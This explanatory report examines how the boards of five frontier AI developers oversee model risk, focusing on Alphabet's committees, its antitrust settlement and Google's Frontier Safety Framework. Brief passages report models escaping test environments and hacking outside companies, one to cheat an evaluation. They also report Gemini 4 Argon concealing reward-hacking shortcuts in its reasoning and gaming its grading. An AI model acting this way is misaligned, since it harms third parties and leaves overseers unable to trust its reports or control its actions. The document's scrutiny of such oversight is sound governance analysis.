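# Board oversight of AI risk at Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

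## What a board of directors can decide about an AI model

A company's board of directors is legally responsible for governing it. The board chooses the chief executive and can dismiss them, so it is normally the only body inside the company that can overrule its top manager. Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), OpenAI and Anthropic all develop frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Such models may help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons, and they may act in ways their developers did not intend. Whether a board could stop such a model depends on legal details that differ a good deal between the five companies.

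### The board and the managers

Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, the board either manages the company or directs others who manage it. According to Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks, every American state has its own version of this rule, including Washington, where Microsoft is incorporated. Shareholders own the company but do not run it. They elect directors and vote on a few large matters such as mergers. They can also submit shareholder proposals for a vote at the annual meeting, but these usually do not bind the board.

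In practice, other people do nearly all of the company's work under the board's direction. Most directors have other jobs, and they act only as a group, by majority vote. They hire a chief executive to make the daily decisions.

Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, last revised in January 2026, the board has a fairly typical role. Directors select the chair and the chief executive, evaluate strategy, monitor results against the operating plan and oversee risk. The guidelines mention "product innovation" only as one source of the risks that directors watch, and they reserve no particular product decision for the board. Alphabet also calls the guidelines a flexible framework and disclaims any binding legal obligation. Startup boards do much the same work. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes boards that hire and fire senior managers, approve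 budgets and advise on big choices such as a sale of the company. Their membership differs from Alphabet's because venture investors usually want board seats in return for their money.

Dismissing the chief executive is the strongest of these powers and the least precise. A director who objects to a single model but has no other way to act on it has to threaten the leadership of the whole company. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back as chief executive within a week.

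### Committees and their charters

Boards divide their work among committees, small groups of directors that each handle a subject such as audit or pay. A committee's charter states what it must oversee and what it may do. Delaware law lets a board give a committee any of its powers over running the business, except the power to change the bylaws or to approve most matters that legally require a shareholder vote. A Delaware board could therefore, without a new law or a shareholder vote, give a committee of three directors the right to forbid a model's release.

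Two of Alphabet's board committees have very different powers. Under the charter of the *Executive Committee*, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, may exercise whatever management powers the full board delegates to them by resolution. Under its October 2025 charter, the *Risk and Compliance Committee* is to "assist the Board in its oversight" of many of the company's risks. Its members review risks with management and can investigate, with full access to books, records, facilities and employees. They can also hire their own lawyers and consultants at Alphabet's expense. The committee therefore has strong rights to information, but apart from approving changes to the code of conduct, it can do little more than report and recommend to the full board.

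The charter does not mention AI. It covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks in general, and it excludes any risk that the board or another committee oversees directly. Alphabet's Audit Committee also reviews "major risk exposures", so oversight of AI depends largely on how the directors divide it between the two committees. A commentator in Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight* made the general point that most committees deal with risk to some degree and so need clear mandates. By contrast, the charter of Microsoft's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee explicitly includes responsible AI.

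Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a board-level AI safety committee at every AI startup. This would at least put AI safety on some directors' agenda, but their power to act on it would still depend on the charter.

### Votes and duties

In the simplest kind of company, each share has one vote, and whoever holds most of the shares elects the board. Multi-class shares break that link by giving some shares more votes than others, or different voting rights. Mark Zuckerberg controls the vote at Meta through such shares while owning a minority of the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, places Anthropic's founders in the same tradition.

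Delaware also lets a company create a class of shares that elects its own directors. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. OpenAI and Anthropic both use special shares to put the choice of directors in the hands of people other than their investors. At OpenAI the special shares are called Class N, and they would let the company's nonprofit parent keep control of the board even if it sold its entire 26% stake, as Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains. (Anthropic, confusingly, uses the name Class N for shares with almost no voting rights at all.)

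Directors owe legal duties regardless of who elected them. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* names two, loyalty and care. Loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of one's own, and care means becoming properly informed before deciding. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally defer to directors who have done both, even when their decision turns out badly. Directors are therefore unlikely to lose in court whether they delay a profitable AI model on safety grounds or approve a risky one after a proper briefing. Directors also have a duty of oversight, which requires them to set up a system for learning of serious risks and to act on warnings, though shareholders who sue over it seldom win.

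In an ordinary company, shareholders' interests are what count in the end. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh other considerations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its sale of shares to the public, lists three things its directors must balance: the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. No formula determines how much weight each one gets. PBC status gives directors legal protection if they choose to be cautious, but it probably does not force them to be.

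OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors face a stricter rule on safety and security. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records the terms on which the state agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, requires them to consider only the company's mission on these questions, and not shareholders' financial interests.

### Which decisions could reach a board

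Between first planning a frontier model and releasing it to the public, a company has to make at least five decisions that matter for safety and that directors might want a say in.

- Starting a large training run. Training is the process by which a model acquires its abilities, and at the frontier it takes enormous computing power. Directors mostly meet this decision as a question of spending. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and Alphabet (2026), in the statement it sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, described its board as overseeing AI infrastructure as a long-term investment. Directors who approve contracts like these have gone some way towards approving the training, possibly years before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.
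- Using the model inside the company before release. Staff may set a new model to work on code or experiments well before any customer sees it. This is easy for a board to miss, and it can do harm all the same. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in order to cheat on an evaluation.
- Releasing it. The release decision is the decision to make a model available outside the company, with or without conditions. A condition might be that only selected customers get access.
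- Securing the weights. These are the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The choices concern how much to spend on security and which employees have access. Directors are likely to see them under the heading of cybersecurity.
- Pausing after an incident. A company may withdraw a model, restrict it or suspend training. It may have hours to decide, while the Risk and Compliance Committee at Alphabet, for example, has to meet only four times a year.

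Developers handle much of this through a safety framework, a company's published rules for how it tests models for severe risks and what it must do when a model crosses a threshold. One threshold might be the ability to give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and a model that reached it would need certain safeguards before release.

Executives usually apply these rules. Under OpenAI's framework, as described in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. It is less clear how Anthropic makes this decision. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit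 mandate to defer to the board on such questions. If the board has no part in the decision, managers who also answer for the company's revenue judge whether the model is safe.

### Oversight and authority

Directors who have oversight of a decision are informed about it and can ask questions, but only those with authority can change the outcome. Directors with oversight alone may still achieve quite a lot, because an executive who ignores them knows they can bring the matter to the full board. If the executive goes ahead anyway, the directors can only try to persuade their colleagues or resign.

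Among the five companies, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, has the clearest authority. Under the agreement with California, it can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. This is a stop power, a formal right to delay or forbid a model's training, internal use or release. The agreement's explicit wording about a halt covers release. The committee also has a mandate to oversee and review model development, and a separate contract is meant to give it a right to approve actions relating to safety, so its power over a training run is harder to judge from the agreement alone.

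The committee's power to stop a model also does not come from votes on the company's own board. Its chair, Zico Kolter, attends that board's meetings without a vote, as does Paul Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation appointed to the committee in 2026. A seat on that board does not by itself give a person the power to stop a model.

Five questions bring out how much authority the directors of a given company have.

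1. Who chooses the directors, and who can remove them? According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive's own votes are in a much weaker position to refuse him something.
2. What are the directors told? Managers control most of the information, and the law does little to make directors dig for more. Delaware fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the reports of the company's officers, and that would seem to include a reassuring safety report.
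3. What can they stop? A right to halt a release is worth less if the model has already been at work inside the company for months.
4. Whose interests must they weigh? The answer affects what directors can openly give as a reason, as well as what a court might later make of it.
5. Who can overrule them, or hold them to their duty? Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees without a financial stake, elects a majority of the directors. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Outside the company, attorneys general may have a say, and shareholders can bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf that usually targets its own directors or officers.

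In late 2026 the basic arrangements were these:

| Company | Legal form | Who elects the board | Body that handles AI risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders; the founders' shares carry extra votes | Risk and Compliance Committee and Audit Committee, as part of general risk |
| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders, with one vote per share | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee |
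| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes | Board committees, among them Audit & Risk Oversight |
| OpenAI | PBC under the control of a nonprofit | The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | SSC, a committee of the nonprofit's board |
| Anthropic | PBC | The LTBT elects four of seven directors; a general vote, in which the founders hold 50.1%, elects three | The full board; its role in release decisions is unclear |

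## Alphabet's board committees and their mandate over AI

Until October 2025, the Audit and Compliance Committee of Alphabet's board, whose main job was to oversee the accounts, also oversaw most of the company's major risks. Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024), sent to shareholders before that year's annual meeting, lists three groups of risk that the committee oversaw: financial risks; operations and infrastructure risks; and a third group that included data privacy and security, competition, regulation, civil and human rights, sustainability and reputation.

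The committee's charter did not list AI, and in 2024 some shareholders asked the board to add it. The board recommended voting against the proposal, arguing that the existing categories already covered AI and that a subject's absence from the charter did not show how much time the committee spent on it. Directors can indeed discuss subjects the charter doesn't list, but this also means that outsiders can learn very little about the oversight of AI from the charter.

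In October 2025, Alphabet's board split the committee in two. The Audit Committee kept oversight of the accounts and infrastructure, and a new Risk and Compliance Committee took over most of the rest. Neither committee's charter mentions AI. The split resulted from a lawsuit about antitrust, which partly explains why the new committee is much better at receiving information than at stopping company actions.

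### The lawsuit behind the new committee

In December 2021 two public pension funds, one for Detroit's police and firefighters and one for Bucks County employees, filed derivative suits against Alphabet's directors. They alleged that for more than a decade the board had failed to deal with antitrust risks in Google's search, advertising and app store businesses, despite many warnings. The directors denied wrongdoing. The court paused the case for most of its duration while the antitrust cases against Google went ahead, and the two sides negotiated with the help of a retired judge.

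They reached a deal in the spring of 2025. The *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025), which the funds' law firm, Scott+Scott, filed that May, required Alphabet to create the new committee, maintain two compliance councils of senior managers and preserve the chat messages of employees involved in litigation. Alphabet also had to spend at least $500 million on compliance over up to ten years. None of this money goes directly to shareholders.

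Rita Lin, the federal judge in the case, noted in *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that Alphabet had promised to spend $500 million in total, not an additional $500 million, and asked how much it had planned to spend anyway. In *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), Alphabet's lawyers called the sum a guaranteed minimum. They said that the company did not track all such spending centrally, and that any split between additional spending and what would have happened anyway was "purely speculative". They argued that the settlement was valuable because it made a discretionary expense compulsory.

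The next day, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2025), Lin asked for Alphabet's best estimate for each of the past five years and wrote that it "strains credulity" that the company would have none.

Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (August 2025) put Alphabet's commitment of $500 million over ten years at nearly four times what the company had spent on "regulatory readiness" over the previous three. Per year, that is an increase from a little over $40 million to $50 million. The additional amount is therefore probably small if Alphabet spends the money only as fast as it has to. It may well spend it faster, and its lawyer urged the judge not to think of the money as a routine annual expense.

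The committee itself was new. At a hearing in July, Alphabet's lawyer said that "the committee is a hundred percent this lawsuit" and doubted that the company would otherwise have agreed to it. The board's chair, John Hennessy, later gave shareholders a different account. His letter in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) presents the committee as a sign of the board's "commitment to robust oversight" and connects it with the issues that generative AI raises, but does not mention the lawsuit.

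Lin gave final approval on September 30, 2025, but awarded the funds' lawyers $37 million of the $80 million they wanted, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. She entered the final judgment on October 22, the day the board adopted the two charters. The court keeps jurisdiction over how Alphabet interprets and carries out the settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025).

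This had little to do with AI safety. The settlement terms identify competition as a key area of risk and do not mention AI. The funds' lawyers did raise AI in their August motion, but their concern was that Google might use its dominance to push its own AI products on the companies that distribute its search engine, which would be a problem even if the products were safe.

### What the settlement asks of the committee

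The committee's own obligations are light and do not require it to approve or reject anything. It must receive periodic updates on the company's principal risks and on improvements to compliance. By the end of March 2027, 18 months after final approval, it must also receive a report on how Alphabet is carrying out the board-level reforms, and it may ask for more reports after that. These terms last at least four years, until September 2029.

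The board can also change any of these terms sooner, including the one that created the committee, if it decides in good faith that the term has become contrary to the company's best interests. It must first take outside legal advice, record its reasons and give the funds' lawyers 30 days' notice. The change must be narrow and fit the purposes of the settlement, so the board would have trouble justifying abolishing the committee outright.

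Two groups of managers support the committee. The Trust & Compliance Council includes senior vice presidents who report to the chief executive, and it meets at least quarterly. A steering committee of vice presidents works below it and meets at least six times a year. Kent Walker, Alphabet's chief legal officer, co-chairs the council and also oversees the teams in charge of responsible AI development. The directors therefore probably get much of their information about AI risk through the executives who manage it.

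The settlement gives compliance staff "a continuing advisory and oversight role" and requires them to work closely with product teams. It does not explicitly authorize them to block product decisions, though perhaps they will in practice. The funds' lawyers made the reforms sound tougher in their August motion, writing that profitable product decisions "will be blocked if they are not compliant".

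In June, Lin had asked how the proposed committee would help with directors who had already heard the warnings. The funds alleged that directors had heard them repeatedly and ignored them because insiders controlled the board, but the committee seemed to her designed to make sure that directors heard warnings. Alphabet left the question for the funds to answer, and the settlement did not change the founders' extra votes. By the July hearing, Lin apparently thought the committee worth having anyway, because it could "raise the alarm when it needs to be raised".

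Her question applies equally to AI. If the committee learns that a model is dangerous and tells the full board, it has done everything the settlement requires, even if most of the directors still want to release the model.

### The two charters

Here is how the Risk and Compliance Committee's charter compares with Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter*, which the board revised at the same time:

| Subject | Audit Committee | Risk and Compliance Committee |
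| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks named | Financial matters; operations and infrastructure, especially reliability, business continuity and capacity | Legal, policy, reputational and operational risks; compliance with laws and regulations |
| AI named? | No | No |
| Meetings | At least four a year, with minutes | At least four a year, with minutes |
| Reports to the full board | No general duty, but recommendations on particular matters such as the annual accounts | "As necessary or appropriate", or when the board asks |
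| Investigations | Any matter brought to its attention, with full access to records and employees | The same |
| Outside advisers | Hires and dismisses its own, at Alphabet's expense | The same |
| What it can approve or refuse | The auditors and their services, deals with insiders, changes to several financial policies | Changes to the code of conduct |
| Power to stop a model | None | None |

Most of this is ordinary for a large company. The right to hire advisers could matter a good deal for AI, because the committee could pay its own experts to examine a model's test results without asking management first. Managers responsible for risk may also contact the Risk and Compliance Committee directly at any time, so they can raise concerns without going through the chief executive.

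More junior staff have fewer formal channels for raising concerns. The Audit Committee must run a channel for anonymous complaints from employees, but only about accounting, auditing and internal controls. The other charter has no equivalent for a researcher who thinks a model is unsafe. The settlement lists anonymous hotlines among the tools that Alphabet's compliance staff should consider, but it does not guarantee that complaints will reach a director.

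The Risk and Compliance Committee oversees the risks "facing Alphabet and its businesses". If a Google model could help someone make a biological weapon, the committee would have to treat this as a legal or reputational danger to the company. That is probably enough to get the matter onto the agenda, because such a disaster would be terrible for Google too. The directors have much less reason to spend time on harm that affects other people but not Alphabet.

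Under its charter, Alphabet's Audit Committee must review and approve every related-party transaction, meaning a deal between the company and its insiders or their close relatives. The committee's three directors can therefore block such a deal, but they have no similar power over the release of a frontier model.

The Risk and Compliance Committee could still try to claim a stop power under the catch-all clause at the end of its charter's list of responsibilities. The clause lets it "take such other actions" as it or the board considers necessary or desirable for its oversight work. I doubt the attempt would get far, because the charter defines the committee's purpose as assisting the board, and the board can replace the committee's members at any time.

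### The missing words on civil and human rights

At the 2026 annual meeting, investors led by the Shareholder Association for Research & Education, on behalf of a Canadian church's pension plan, asked the board to give the Audit Committee formal oversight of AI. They complained that the October 2025 changes had removed oversight of civil and human rights, which Alphabet had added to the committee's duties in 2020.

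They are right about the wording. Civil and human rights appeared in the 2024 account of the old committee's duties but appear in neither current charter. But other subjects disappeared too, including sustainability, data privacy and even competition, which the lawsuit was about. Alphabet seems to have replaced a list of topics with a few broad categories, and nothing suggests that it singled out human rights.

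The change still matters more for some topics than for others. Competition and privacy are heavily regulated, so they remain in the mandate as legal risks. Human rights issues often affect only a company's reputation, unless a specific law applies. Human rights was also the topic on the old list that came closest to giving directors a reason to consider people outside the company, which is what one would want from a committee that looks at dangerous AI models.

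The board replied that its broad categories let the committees be "nimble and flexible", and that the full board is responsible for the human rights risks of AI. Both points may be true, but restoring four words to a charter would hardly have reduced the directors' flexibility.

### Three directors on both committees

The funds' lawyers had complained that legal risk was "competing for attention with financial controls" under the old Audit and Compliance Committee. They got a second committee, but in mid-2026 Alphabet listed the same three directors on each: Marty Chávez, Robin Washington and Roger Ferguson, who chairs both. The same three had made up the old committee.

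Because of this overlap, it hardly matters which committee a risk belongs to, since the same directors hear about it either way. But the overlap also demands more of those directors' time. The Audit Committee alone met thirteen times in 2025. Washington is also the president and chief operating and financial officer of Salesforce, a large software company, and she chairs Alphabet's compensation committee. Ferguson is chief investment officer of a venture capital firm and sits on the boards of two other public companies.

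Ferguson and Washington were also among the directors the pension funds had sued. Chávez joined the board in 2022, after the suit began. The settlement includes no admission of fault, and experience of any past failures could even be useful. Still, anyone who believed the funds' allegations would probably have wanted some new people.

Judging by the biographies Alphabet gave shareholders in 2026, none of the three is an AI specialist. Ferguson is an economist and lawyer who was vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve and later ran the financial company TIAA. Washington has spent most of her career in corporate finance. Chávez comes closest, with a master's degree in computer science and a doctorate in medical information sciences. He co-founded two technology companies and was chief information officer and chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs.

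The board has more technical knowledge outside its risk committee. Hennessy is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, runs a laboratory that uses AI to design enzymes. They are the only members of the nominating and corporate governance committee. Neither sits on the risk committee, though all directors can attend its meetings.

When Alphabet's board defended its knowledge of AI in 2026, it cited the founders and Sundar Pichai first. They surely know more about AI than most of the other directors. But Pichai set the AI strategy that the other directors have to judge, so his expertise is a poor substitute for theirs.

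### How the full board oversees AI

Alphabet answers most of these criticisms by saying that AI is too important to leave to a committee and that the whole board oversees it. This was already part of its position in 2024, when the board told shareholders that its meetings "regularly and extensively" covered AI. At that time, however, the Audit and Compliance Committee still had a definite role. Alphabet reported that senior managers regularly briefed the committee on the development of new AI technology, its use in products and the related business plans. The committee and senior managers then updated the full board on the risks.

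By 2026, the board was describing AI strategy as a subject for all the directors, "not just a single committee", and the Risk and Compliance Committee as helping with AI risks "as needed". In its 2026 reply, Alphabet no longer told shareholders that a committee received regular briefings on AI development, though the briefings may well continue.

There is a good case for having the full board oversee AI, because AI now affects nearly everything Alphabet does and only the full board can replace the chief executive. Using the full board also brings Hennessy and Arnold into the discussion. However, three of the ten directors are Pichai and the two founders, so the people responsible for much of the strategy are present when the board reviews it. The independent directors also meet without them at every regularly scheduled board meeting.

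The Risk and Compliance Committee's charter excludes risks that the full board oversees directly. If AI is one of these, as the board's account to shareholders suggests, the charter, read literally, gives the committee no responsibility for AI. Alphabet evidently does not read the charter that way, but it is hard to tell from the documents which directors would have to follow up on a problem with a particular model between board meetings.

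Alphabet's full board met only eight times in 2025, up from six in 2023. The Risk and Compliance Committee, formed that October, met once in 2025, and the Executive Committee did not meet.

Managers assess risks across the company once a year and report the most serious ones, along with their plans for dealing with them, to the board and its committees. The full board oversees cybersecurity itself, so the theft of a model's weights would presumably come before all ten directors. The 2026 statement also mentions an annual report on responsible AI and model cards, which are public summaries of how a model works and how it performed in tests.

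Alphabet does not say in either year's reply on AI oversight whether directors see the safety tests of a frontier model before its release, or whether they have ever voted on a release. In a passage of the 2026 reply about how it manages risk "at the operational level", Alphabet says that it regularly weighs the risks and benefits of new technologies before releasing them, but it mentions no role for the board. It also mentions progress on "governance structures for AI product launches", again without describing any role for directors. In a separate reply about misinformation, Alphabet says that internal committees drawn from senior management and the board oversee how it manages AI risks, but it does not say whether those committees can stop a release.

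## How Google decides on a model below board level

Alphabet's directors may never vote on a frontier model, so managers at Google probably decide whether one is safe to release. Google DeepMind, a division of Google, builds and tests the company's frontier models, which belong to the Gemini family. Koray Kavukcuoglu has run the division day to day since August 2026 and reports to Sundar Pichai, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and led it until then, became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.

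These managers work under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1, from April 2026, is the fourth since May 2024, and the law now requires large developers to publish a similar document. Google describes in some detail how it tests a model, but gives much less detail about who decides what to do with the results.

### Tests and thresholds

Google runs two kinds of tests before releasing a model. Development evaluations help the team improve the model, and assurance evaluations inform the release decision. According to Google's model cards, people outside the development team run the assurance evaluations and keep the test questions from the developers so that nobody can train the model to pass. These testers are not independent of Google itself.

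For the most severe risks, Google also carries out what it calls a critical capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. Testers measure how close the model is to having certain dangerous abilities and compare the results with two sets of thresholds, called critical and tracked capability levels. A model at a critical level could cause severe harm if Google added no safeguards, while one at a tracked level could cause harm that is "significant" but not severe.

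| Risk | Tracked level | Critical level | Recommended security for the weights at the critical level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | Helps the same people enough to add severe harm | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm | 2+ |
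| Manipulation | None | Changes beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations enough to add severe harm | 2+ |
| AI research and loss of human control | Google cannot rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| | | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | 4 |

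The security levels come from a scale by RAND, an American research organization, in which higher levels protect against stronger attackers. Google added the plus sign to level 2 to mark extra measures against dishonest insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Google recommends level 4 only on the understanding that the whole industry adopts it.

Google also sets an alert threshold a little below each critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyzes the danger with internal experts, and with external ones if it sees a need. It then draws up a response plan. Staff build safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use or checking who its users are. They try to break these safeguards and write an assessment of the remaining risk. A model that has reached a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards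 have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level.

As a last step, "the appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google may release a model that has reached a tracked or critical level. That function can therefore block the release.

Whoever decides on a model at Google has a lot of discretion. Google admits that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and it wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". For the three kinds of misuse, reviewers may also consider what competitors have released. If another company's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google's release probably adds little danger. This reasoning is sound for any single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

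The framework does not explicitly require approval for a model that has reached neither kind of threshold, and Google treats the risk of such a model as acceptable. Google can therefore accept a model's risk based on the testers' finding that it falls short of every threshold, before any senior body reviews the model. That finding is hard to get right because a model may have abilities that the tests failed to bring out.

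Google scrutinizes internal use of a model less than its external release. If a model has reached a threshold for AI research or loss of control, the framework requires approval for internal use only when that use is high-risk, such as automating AI research or building security systems. For the weapons, cyberattack and manipulation thresholds, it requires approval only for external release. Google regards its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, as enough protection against its own staff misusing a model.

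A review just before release comes too late to prevent damage that a model does earlier, during testing. In May 2026, Gemini got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and hacked into three companies. Google confirmed this only in September, after a *Wall Street Journal* investigation (Schoon, 2026, *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago*).

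### Who gives the approval

The framework does not identify "the appropriate governance function". In its three-sentence section on governance, Google writes that it has a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure", that it has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", and that these include legal, compliance and safety reviews with a procedure for escalating problems.

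The framework never mentions Alphabet's board. The word "internal" and the list of reviews suggest that the governance function is made up of managers, though it could be a committee of directors. The "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review new versions of the framework might include the board, but Google doesn't specify.

In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a member of GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, welcomed most of the new version but found this section thin because it leaves out who can block a release, how escalation works and what happens when internal teams disagree. The critic also pointed out that Google never explains where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. This matters for approval because only a model at the critical level needs a safety case.

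Google used to be more specific. In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google named three bodies that might approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold:

- The AGI Safety Council of Google DeepMind. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, led the council in 2025, and it analyzed extreme risks and recommended safety measures.
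- The Responsibility and Safety Council of Google DeepMind. In 2025 its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the division's chief operating officer, and Helen King, who was in charge of responsibility. It checked research and projects against Google's published AI principles.
- The Trust & Compliance Council, the group of senior vice presidents that now supports the board's Risk and Compliance Committee.

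Even when the framework named the three councils, it let Google choose among them. But readers could at least see a possible route from a dangerous test result to the board, because the Trust & Compliance Council deals with a committee of directors. The councils may all still exist and do the same work, but because the framework no longer names them, outsiders can't tell which one has the final say, or whether a single executive now has it.

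### Gemini 4 Argon

Kavukcuoglu announced Google's Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026. He wrote in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that the model was "rolling out soon" and was meant for coding, office work and defense against cyberattacks. Google gave it first to trusted cyber defenders, without the usual restrictions on cyber tasks, and planned to release it later to developers, businesses and consumers, according to Zorz (2026) in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*.

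Releasing a model in stages like this is a sensible precaution because it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. It also makes the choice of first users one of the main safeguards. The framework lets Google skip the critical capability assessment for small, low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. This applies even when the model has already reached a threshold. Argon's first release may have qualified for this exception, or Google may have finished the full assessment beforehand.

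Two weeks later, on October 13, Google published a blog post on the model's safety and updated its model card. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from the same month, is more than 90 pages long and covers each area of risk in the framework. Outside testers examined the model for weapons, cyber and manipulation risks. Google's staff also checked whether Argon could tell that it was being tested and whether it deliberately did badly, because either would make the other results less reliable.

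Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, though Argon was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. This implies that the model had not reached the critical level for speeding up AI progress. The report also assesses loss of control at length, including whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions. A year earlier, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) had described the company's approach to misaligned models as exploratory.

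Google normally avoids penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that the company penalized one by accident during a training run, with a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts. Afterwards the model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A director who heard only the first figure would have been misled, and would have needed to know quite a lot about AI training to ask for the second.

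Dragan and Popa also reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Neither the framework nor any other public record identifies the person or council that decided whether these results were good enough. Alphabet's replies to shareholders about AI oversight do not make clear whether directors see such results before a release.

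The public has had less information about other models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in 2025 before publishing a model card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to be open about its models' capabilities and risks. On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had run development and assurance evaluations before the release and that a report was "forthcoming", but it had still not appeared a week later.

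In late November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed neither Gemini 4 Carbon nor Gemini 4 Neon, two models that followed Argon. Google had released Neon on November 18, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. There may be an innocent explanation, because Google can treat both models as new versions of Argon if they grew out of the same original training run. It then needs a fresh assessment only if Google itself judges that their abilities have increased enough to undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

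### What DeepMind's founders asked for

DeepMind's founders had wanted people outside Google to have a say in such decisions. Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010. When Google bought it in January 2014, they got Google to promise an ethics board as part of the deal.

On paper, this board may have been very powerful. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine published by *The Economist*, that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. According to Hodson's unnamed source, it gave the ethics board control over DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind created it. If so, DeepMind's founders had secured a much stronger power than any Alphabet's risk committee has today. But that power covered only AGI and would have done little about earlier models. Google and DeepMind did not publish the agreement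 or a list of the board's members, so outsiders could not check any of this.

According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), the ethics board met in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Sam Teller, then Musk's chief of staff, told Isaacson that Musk left convinced that Google's leaders did not intend to accept limits on their power. Musk was hardly a neutral witness, since he co-founded OpenAI as a competitor a few months later. His departure to a rival also points to a practical difficulty with such boards, because outsiders who know enough about AI to be useful often have their own interests in the field. The ethics board does not seem to have met again.

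The founders then tried to change DeepMind's legal form. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman described a plan to turn it into a "global interest company", with a board of independent trustees in addition to its ordinary directors. DeepMind would have kept working with Google, but people outside Google would have had a formal role in governing it. The two sides never settled the terms that would have determined how far the trustees could overrule Google.

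Google ended the talks with DeepMind in 2021. Hassabis told staff that April that the effort was over and that DeepMind would instead answer to an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives. Parmy Olson first reported the story in the *Wall Street Journal* in May, citing people familiar with the negotiations. They said DeepMind's founders had considered a structure used by nonprofits because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology.

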